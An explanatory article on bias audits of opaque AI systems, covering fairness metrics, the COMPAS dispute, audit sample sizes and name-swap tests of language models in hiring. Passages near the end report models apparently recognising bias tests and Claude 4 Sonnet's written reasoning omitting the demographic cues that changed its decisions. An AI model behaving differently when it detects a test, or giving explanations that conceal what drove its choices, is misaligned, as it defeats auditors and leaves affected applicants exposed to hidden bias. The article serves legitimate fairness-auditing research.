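# Auditing opaque AI systems for bias, and certifying them as fair

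## What is a bias audit, and what makes a model opaque?

A bias audit is a systematic check of whether a decision system disadvantages people because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. These systems rank job applicants, score borrowers and select social media posts for removal. Many now use deep learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit past examples. The weights determine how the model will handle every future application, but nobody can tell by reading them whether the model treats women worse than men, so auditors have to find out by other means.

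Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed beforehand. They classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation under audit. An internal auditor works for the organisation, an external auditor is independent but under contract to it, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, has no contract with it. A retrospective audit examines decisions that a system has already made, while a prospective audit tests the system before release or on cases that have not yet come up. An audit may examine the provider, which builds or sells the model, or the deployer, which uses it to make decisions, and these are often different organisations. Setting the criteria is difficult in a bias audit because someone has to define what counts as unfair, and the candidate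 definitions conflict.

### Secrecy and complexity

A model can be hard to inspect because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this distinction and puts deep learning in the second group. Burrell had earlier identified another source of opacity, the technical illiteracy of the people looking, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts. A court order can end secrecy and an expert can make up for illiteracy, but neither helps much when a network's own engineers can't interpret its weights. In the strict sense, a model is opaque if nobody can explain its decisions by reading its parameters, whether or not its owner keeps them secret.

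COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, although its task does not need much complexity. In 2016 its maker, Northpointe, gave the investigative newsroom ProPublica the basics of the formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Rudin reports that a model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest just as accurately, and anyone can check its rules. Rudin argues more broadly that simple models often match complicated ones when the data have meaningful columns, such as age or income, so some opacity is the provider's choice. The argument is weaker for images, where deep learning is much more accurate and where, as Rudin grants, interpretability is much harder even to define.

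A deep network would remain opaque even with full disclosure. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns the finished model has encoded, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how training produced them. Designers with access to every step of training can still face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl trace it to features of training itself: small changes in the starting weights can lead to a very different result, each update feeds into the next, and the course of training depends on the particular data. They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how such systems learn. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a model is fair just from knowing how it was trained. As Cen and Alur point out, the same training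 data can yield many models that differ in fairness as well as accuracy.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

An employer worried about bias might remove sex and race from the data, an approach computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss it as ineffective because of redundant encodings, meaning that a model can infer the removed attribute from other features. A feature that carries such information is called a proxy. Postcodes are the usual example, since they can correlate strongly with ethnicity, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes. In hiring, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point to the languages an applicant speaks as a proxy.

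A model can be biased without ill will on anyone's part. Suppose that a firm's managers rarely promoted people who had taken a career break, and that 30 in every 100 women on its files had taken one but only 5 in every 100 men. A model fitted to those promotions will give people lower scores for career breaks, and so will reject women more often, even though it is never given anyone's sex. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) studies scoring rules that use a person's features but not their group, and notes that such rules can still be biased between groups.

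Deleting data on group membership also makes auditing harder. An auditor has to know who belongs to which group to compare them, so a firm that never recorded race will struggle to show that it treats people of different races alike.

### What "fair" could mean

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two selection rates, 0.50 - 0.40 = 0.10. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. This model is exactly at the threshold, and selecting one fewer woman would lower its ratio to 0.78. The same gap can correspond to a very different ratio. If a model selects 15% of men and 5% of women, the gap is still 0.10,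 but the impact ratio is 0.33.

Both measures require only each applicant's group and the decision made about them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells auditing software, think the impact ratio is appealing for New York City's law on hiring tools because an employer can compute it without knowing who would have done the job well.

Selection rates alone don't show whether a model made mistakes. Suppose it picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If those 90 are exactly the people who could do the job well, it made no mistakes. If another ten women could also do the job well, it missed them. The gap in selection rates is 0.10 and the ratio is 0.8 in both cases. Equal selection rates would not prove much either. Hardt and colleagues observe that a firm could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another and still satisfy demographic parity, as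 long as the percentages matched. This can happen unintentionally when a firm has little data on one of the groups.

Their own proposal, equalized odds, brings in the true outcome. Write Y = 1 for a person who would do the job well and Y = 0 for one who would not, Ŷ = 1 for a decision to select, and A for the group. Equalized odds holds when Ŷ is independent of A given Y, which for two groups means

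Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

With y = 1, this equates the true-positive rates, so able men and able women have the same chance of selection. With y = 0, it equates the false-positive rates, which are the chances of selection among people who would do badly. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true-positive rates. The error-free model in the example passes both tests. The model that missed ten able women fails both, with true-positive rates of 1.0 for men and 0.8 for women. Y is difficult to measure because an employer seldom learns how the people it turned away would have performed.

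Calibration compares people with the same score rather than the same outcome. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score have the same likelihood of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, the corresponding condition is predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who have a good outcome, to be the same in every group.

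All of these are averages over groups, and an average can hide a good deal of arbitrary treatment. Individual fairness, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires that similar people receive similar treatment. It needs a metric d(x, y), running from 0 to 1, for how far apart two people are with respect to the task. If M(x) is the distribution of outcomes for person x, and D measures the distance between two distributions, the condition is

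D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Two applicants at distance 0.05, for instance, may differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of selection. The formula is simple, but it requires a metric for the distance between applicants. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a metric among "the most challenging aspects of our framework", and suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

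Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), is a test of whether a decision is fair to an individual. A decision passes if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Testing this takes more than swapping "female" for "male" on a form, because sex may have influenced other entries, such as a career break. Auditors need a causal model to work out which entries would have changed, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes explicit. Someone must also first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, and two honest auditors could choose differently.

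Hardt and colleagues prove that group statistics cannot always stand in for these harder notions. They call a test oblivious if it uses only the joint statistics of decision, group and true outcome, as demographic parity and equalized odds do. Situations with different underlying causes, and intuitively different verdicts on fairness, can produce identical joint statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them, however large the sample.

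### Why no system can pass every test

Simple arithmetic can prevent a system from passing every group measure, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to approve only systems that pass them all. Suppose a group has N applicants, of whom a fraction p, the base rate, would do the job well.

- The model correctly selects TPR × p × N people, where TPR is the true-positive rate.
- Those people make up a fraction PPV of everyone it selects, so the number selected is TPR × p × N / PPV.
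- The wrongly selected are the remainder, TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who would do badly gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This is Chouldechova's identity, with TPR in place of one minus the false-negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model selects nobody suitable or nobody unsuitable. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women would do well in the job, perhaps because fewer women have had the chance to get the training it requires. Suppose also that PPV and TPR are both 0.7 for each sex.

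| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 30 |
| Selected | 50 | 30 |
| Selected, would do well | 35 | 21 |
| Selected, would do badly | 15 | 9 |
| PPV | 35/50 = 0.70 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| TPR | 35/50 = 0.70 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| FPR | 15/50 = 0.30 | 9/70 = 0.13 |

Selected men and women are equally likely to be suitable for the job, and suitable applicants of either sex are equally likely to be selected. But unsuitable men are more than twice as likely to be selected as unsuitable women, so the selection process fails equalized odds. Women are selected at 0.6 times the rate of men, an impact ratio well below the four-fifths threshold.

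Fixing one measure makes another fail. If the model selected 21 of the 70 unsuitable women instead of 9, both false-positive rates would be 0.30, equalized odds would hold, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.84. But only half of the selected women would then turn out well, compared with 70 percent of the selected men. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that when a score means different things for different groups, as it would here, the person who acts on it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

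Their own theorem covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. It shows that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who turn out positive, and the same average score in both groups for people who turn out negative. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positives, and x the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model never errs.

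Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can be nearly satisfied only in cases close to one of the two exceptions, and that the result holds for any method of scoring, including human judgement. The practical effect depends on the base rates. If the base rates in the hiring example were 0.50 and 0.48 instead of 0.50 and 0.30, the false-positive rates would be 0.30 and 0.28, a difference that would concern few regulators.

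### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS scores. In 2016 ProPublica obtained, through a records request, the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, and matched pretrial defendants to their later criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the error tables for 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

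Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and other critics showed that it was well calibrated. ProPublica's own tables support this fairly well. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that the two camps were describing the same facts. Overall, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With base rates this different, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates, and moving the threshold for "high risk" does not remove the imbalance. By ProPublica's counts, if COMPAS had had the same PPV and true-positive rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false-positive rate would have been 27 percent, still far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. Most of the gap therefore follows from the base rates,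 but not all of it.

Chouldechova does not conclude from this that the scores are fair. If a high score brings a harsher penalty than a low one, Black defendants who do not reoffend receive a larger average penalty than white defendants who do not reoffend. The gap equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false-positive rates. If a high score means jail and a low score means no jail, a Black defendant who does not reoffend is about 1.9 times as likely to be jailed as a white defendant who does not reoffend. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduces the disparity, but the odds of being wrongly rated high-risk are still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

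The base rates may also be unreliable. They are based on arrests, and many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, every number above shifts. ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects it and puts the overall two-year reoffending rate at 36.2 percent, down from 45.1 percent. The correction barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates on which ProPublica based its case, but it does change the predictive values Northpointe cited in response.

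ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score even after controlling for prior crimes, future reoffending, age and sex. Rudin objects to reading this as evidence that COMPAS uses race, because the reporters had fitted their own simple model to the scores, and COMPAS may well work differently. Race is not among its 137 inputs, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, and age and criminal history, which correlate with race, might account for the pattern. Rudin's objection seems right, but it concerns how the disparity arises and does not refute the finding that error rates were unequal.

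### Where to look, and with what access

Outsiders could not see the formula, which would have settled the argument over mechanism. ProPublica looked at outcomes after deployment, which is one of three places to search for bias. Another is the data used to build the model, which may include too few people from some groups or reflect skewed past decisions. The third is the running system, which an auditor can probe with test cases or the provider can equip with checks on the system's decisions. Finding no bias in one place does not rule it out in the others. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino observe that a hiring model's outputs may show who ranked highly but not who received or accepted an offer, because interviews and managers' decisions come in between.

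An auditor's access determines what they can do in any of these places. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the main kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (how the output would respond to small changes), and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, documentation, internal test results and deployment records. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and then inspecting every part. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than black-box access, whereas Cen and Alur treat it as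 the minimum and would add to it case by case. ProPublica did not have even black-box access, since it could see real defendants' scores but could not submit invented defendants to be scored.

An audit produces findings, for example that women's selection rate is 0.78 of men's. A certificate is a statement by an identified body that a given system met stated requirements, with a scope and a period of validity. An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate, and Cen and Alur list certification among the reasons for auditing, but many audits are never meant to lead to one. Whether a system can be certified depends mostly on the stated requirements. Using the same data, the employer in the table above, with 50 men and 30 women selected, would earn a certificate of predictive parity but be refused one under the four-fifths rule.

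## What can an auditor learn by querying a model?

The selection rates in the hiring example were exact because the table counted every applicant. An auditor with black-box access usually submits a limited number of cases and records the model's outputs. These cases, called the audit set, are a sample of the people the model will be used on, so the rates calculated from them are estimates, and the error in those estimates limits what the audit can establish. The arithmetic below assumes that auditors get the same outputs as anyone else would, although a provider could arrange for them to get different ones.

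### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the model selects about half of each. If p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

which comes to 0.05. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the auditor knows the gap to within about plus or minus 0.10. An observed gap of 0.08 in favour of men would be compatible with a true gap of 0.18, and also with a slight advantage for women.

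The error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.02 takes about 4,800 people per group, or 9,600 queries if the auditor can choose cases by group. An auditor who has to sample at random needs far more when one group is small. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the same precision takes about 122,000 queries, roughly thirteen times as many. Only about 2,400 of those cases come from the small group, but that is enough because the sample measures the majority's rate almost exactly, so nearly all the permitted error can come from the minority's rate.

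Measuring true-positive rates requires an even larger sample, because only people who would do the job well count towards them. If 30% of applicants would do the job well, the auditor needs about 16,000 people per group to find 4,800 suitable ones, and has to know which ones they are.

### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. A regulator sets a tolerance δ for the gap, say 0.05. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at most δ, and the auditor rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely with a gap that small. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on the auditor to show that the model is not compliant. A certificate might instead require the provider to show that the gap is small.

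The smaller an audit is, the less likely it is to overturn its starting presumption. With 200 people per group, a test that presumes no gap and uses the 5% significance level detects a true gap of 0.10 only about half the time. A report of "no significant disparity" therefore means little without the sample size, and a provider who wants a clean result has a reason to keep the sample small.

How an auditor should balance false accusations against missed violations depends on what the audit is for. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops one test for declaring a violation, which limits false accusations, and another for early warning, which limits missed violations. A regulator about to impose a fine would want the first test, and a firm checking its own model would want the second. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, prefer to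 report an interval instead of a verdict, because a verdict is sensitive to the chosen threshold. A regulator can still turn the interval into a decision, for instance by declaring a violation only when the whole interval lies above the legal limit.

Even a very large audit can only show how a system behaves. Cen and Alur argue that evidence from queries has the advantage of being clearly attributable to the system itself, but concede that it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

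### Groups within groups

An audit that compares men with women and, separately, Black people with white people can miss severe discrimination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common among applicants, the model selects half of each sex and half of each race, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The paper reports that standard training methods produced similar but less extreme violations on real datasets.

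The obvious remedy is to check intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more protected attributes. Their number grows quickly. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, so 18 attributes give 262,144. The sample needed to estimate averages over the whole population grows much more slowly. Kearns and colleagues note that a sample on the order of d/ε² is enough to estimate 2^d such averages to within ε. A tiny group has little weight in these averages, so the auditor still needs enough of its members to estimate the selection rate within it.

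Searching through the groups is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a model for unfairness across a rich class of subgroups is computationally equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the best predictive rule in a class even if no rule fits perfectly. A rule that predicts the model's decisions from protected attributes alone identifies people whom the model treats differently, so searching for mistreated groups amounts to learning such rules. No efficient algorithm is likely to succeed in every case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression to audit for groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. An auditor can directly check any mistreated group that such a search finds, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

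An auditor also cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group, because the people a model wrongly rejects are a group, and every model that makes such errors treats them badly. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which attributes may define a group.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor ran 58 independent tests of a perfectly fair model at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent violation would be about 95%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to account for this. The auditor repeatedly resamples the audit set with replacement and each time records the largest error across all the groups, after scaling for group size. A margin that covers this largest error in 95% of the resamples gives bounds that hold for every group at once. The method needs only the model's predictions and the true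 outcomes on data not used in training. Small groups get wide margins, so the auditor may be unable to certify anything useful about them.

Cherian and Candès use a looser guarantee for flagging problems than for certifying their absence, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age among 6,781 defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data. They flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above the overall rate, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%.

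### When group membership is unknown

These methods require the auditor to know each person's group. Many firms don't have that information for everyone, a problem that also affects New York City's mandatory audits. Suppose a firm knows the sex of 800 of its 1,000 applicants. It selected 200 of the 400 known men and 180 of the 400 known women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. It also selected 100 of the 200 people whose sex it didn't record. If those 100 were all men and the 100 it rejected were all women, the true ratio would be 0.36/0.60 = 0.6. In the opposite case, women would have the higher rate and the ratio for men would be 0.71. These are extremes, but the auditor can't rule them out from the data alone.

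An auditor can instead infer race from surnames and addresses, using census figures on who bears a name and who lives in an area. Mistakes in the inference tend to hide disparities. Suppose a model selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76, and that 20% of the people the auditor puts in each group belong to the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions, the apparent rates are

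- 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.476 for people labelled white
- 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.404 for people labelled Black.

The apparent ratio is 0.85, so a system that fails the four-fifths rule seems to pass it.

Mistakes that are related to the decisions can instead make the audit overstate the gap. For example, inference from addresses works best for Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If the model marks down those postcodes, the applicants whom the auditor labels as Black are the ones the model treats worst. A larger sample fixes neither error. The auditor needs some people who have stated their own race, to measure how often the inference is wrong and for whom.

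### Getting more from each query

Providers may charge for queries or limit their number, so auditors have looked for ways to use fewer. Hartmann and colleagues choose the queries carefully. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), estimates a gap in AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case, such as a toxic comment, above a random negative one. The gap is the AUC for one group minus the AUC for another. BAFA proceeds in rounds:

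1. It queries the model on a small initial sample that covers each group.
2. It trains small language models, called surrogates, to reproduce the scores seen so far to within a set tolerance. Among the surrogates that fit, it looks for the one with the largest AUC gap and the one with the smallest. Their two gaps are the upper and lower bounds.
3. It queries the model on the cases where those two surrogates disagree most, and returns to step 2. It stops when the bounds are close enough together or the budget runs out.

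Hartmann and colleagues tested it on two datasets of about 50,000 texts each. CivilComments contains comments from news sites, which they scored with a toxicity detector. Bias in Bios contains short biographies, from which GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations. The table shows the average number of queries needed to bring the average error below the target. Stratified sampling draws cases at random within each group.

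| Dataset | Target error | BAFA | Surrogates without chosen queries | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the top row comes from an easy case, a toxicity detector that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately biased by flipping training labels for comments about marginalised groups. This produced an AUC gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini had a natural gap of only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The saving for that model was fivefold, and BAFA did worse than simple sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The bounds are also less dependable when the surrogates differ greatly from the audited model, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating them as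 a guarantee in that case. BAFA needs true labels and known group membership, and the repeated training takes a lot of computation, so it suits auditors who are limited more by queries than by computing power.

An auditor can also save queries by stopping early, though not by running an ordinary test after every query and stopping at the first significant result. That gives chance many opportunities to produce a false alarm. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a likelihood ratio with fixed stopping points. After each query, they find the pair of selection rates that best explains the data with a gap above δ, and the pair that best explains it with a gap of at most δ. The statistic is

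Λ = log(best likelihood with gap > δ / best likelihood with gap ≤ δ).

The auditor declares a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, which means a violation explains the data 16 times as well as compliance does. The auditor declares compliance when Λ falls to −1.56, which means compliance explains the data nearly five times as well as a violation does. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the model has selected 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The best-fitting rates are 0.60 and 0.40 if there is a violation, and 0.525 and 0.475 if there isn't, so Λ is 2.28. The auditor has to continue, and if the rates hold steady, the audit will end at about 122 people per group.

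On a standard income dataset, with a model whose selection gap was 0.17, the procedure found the violation in all 20 runs after an average of 191 queries. For a model with a gap of 0.092 on Californian census data, it took 2,349 queries on average and reached the right answer in 75% of runs, while the rest were still inconclusive at the limit of 4,000 queries. A fixed sample of 4,000 gave the right answer every time. For a true-positive gap of 0.075, 80% of runs were inconclusive. A regulator who sets a tolerance should therefore expect many inconclusive audits of systems whose gaps are close to it, and has to say in advance what happens after an inconclusive audit.

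Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tried giving the auditor the model's raw numerical scores, before they were converted into probabilities. This cut the number of queries from 2,349 to 708, but it tested for a gap in average scores rather than a gap in decisions. For true-positive rates, raw scores did not consistently reduce the number of queries. The researchers borrowed their stopping points from a simpler test, and these carry no exact guarantee on error rates.

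### Changing only the name

An auditor testing a language model can invent the applicants, and so doesn't need to find out or guess which group each one belongs to. Paired testing comes from field experiments in which economists sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the name. In the best-known one, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Similarly, the auditor gives the model prompts that differ only in the name, and attributes any systematic difference in the answers to the name.

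Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because both versions share the same qualifications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings and asked whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. With two unpaired groups of that size, the margin would be about 0.9 points if the model selected half the candidates.

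GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that favoured white names. It also favoured men, by 1.9 points. All 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models after initial training first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. That fits the results for OpenAI's models, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend, and the study didn't test the training methods.

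Gaps of this size matter most when an employer selects few people. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a gap of 3.2 percentage points gave an impact ratio of about 0.67, but the same gap would give a ratio of 0.94 at a selection rate of 50%.

### Disagreement about the direction of bias

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly found one for women in models from the same period. Keita's team made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's.

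In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all four models. When the models were assigned the role of an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. When the role was a senior expert, they had a significant effect only in Llama. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording of the résumés.

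The task format may explain some of the remaining conflict. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues in which the same two models preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave them lower salaries when assessing candidates individually. To test the effect of format, Lukk gave 14 models requests for financial help, with names signalling race and sex. When the models rated requests individually from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white claimants and showed no effect for Black claimants.

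Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 between claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, most models almost always split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, with names rotated across them to make the comparison less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise the obvious version as a test of bias, but allows that equal shares may be the right answer to identical requests.

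Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and didn't find it. In hiring, the rating advantage for Black applicants was 0.047 points, about half the size Lukk reported, but neither this difference nor any other of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Extra hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but the study could not have detected one of that size in lending or triage.

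The results also complicate the idea that a model ranks applications equally because it recognises a test. The models ranked otherwise identical applications equally every time, both when the names signalled different races and when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked openly what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time in both cases. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models gave equal ranks because they recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise identical. An auditor learns little either way from an obvious side-by-side comparison, and the disguised version is the better test.

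Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect. An auditor who always listed white names first could mistake this for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats and planting a known disparity in the data to check that the audit can detect it. Their own audit reliably detected planted disparities only when they were much larger than the effects in dispute. This is a reason to read their result as evidence of small bias rather than none.

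### What paired tests miss

A paired test that changes only the applicant's name leaves any proxies in the application unchanged, so a model that marks down career breaks would pass. Comparing selection rates among real applicants would reveal its bias, so a paired test can't replace that comparison.

Names are also a weak signal. In a check on 504 résumés, Keita and colleagues found that models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended, but identified the white versions only 8% of the time and usually answered that they couldn't tell. Other cues may have effects that names don't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone and that the prose of anonymised résumés reveals demographic identity.

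Realistic context can bring out bias that a simple prompt does not. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models to avoid discrimination and gave them real résumés with altered names. With simple prompts, the open models they tested showed gaps in interview rates below 2%. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from one company's description made little difference. When the résumés signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network instead of a name, the models also favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges.

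The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias in newer models, but they used minimal prompts, so their finding doesn't show what those models would do with an employer's full instructions. An auditor should test a deployed system with the deployer's own prompt.

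Many systems write text instead of giving a score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) applies the name swap to résumé summaries, where a slight difference in emphasis could influence the next reader. Such differences are hard to measure. Keita and colleagues found that models' recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness, but this difference largely reflected the wording inserted in the résumés. Names, titles and pronouns alone rarely had a detectable effect.

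Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, pose a further problem because small biases can accumulate. Suppose an agent puts applicants through five independent checks, and men pass each one 90% of the time but women only 88%. A two-point gap at a single check takes a large audit to detect, but over all five it grows to six points, with 59% of men and 53% of women getting through.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) extended testing to everyday decisions, though each was still a single choice between two actions. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 invented characters per group, and collected 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently. For example, when the choice was between formal and informal communication, Native American and Pacific Islander characters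 chose the formal option 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. The characters also differed in background and personality, so the comparison was less controlled than one that changes only a name.

The 506 scenarios don't show how common such bias is, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for it. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a demographic trait, and rewrote a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference. With up to four attempts per combination, each tested at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at most about 150 false findings, so it can't explain most of the 506 scenarios, but it may explain some.

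They then asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. Participants prioritized high-stakes decisions, situations relevant to many people, and cases where every character in a group made the same choice. They gave less weight to the size of the disparity. Some also excused differences that matched their own stereotypes. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm on meeting a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another thought it realistic.

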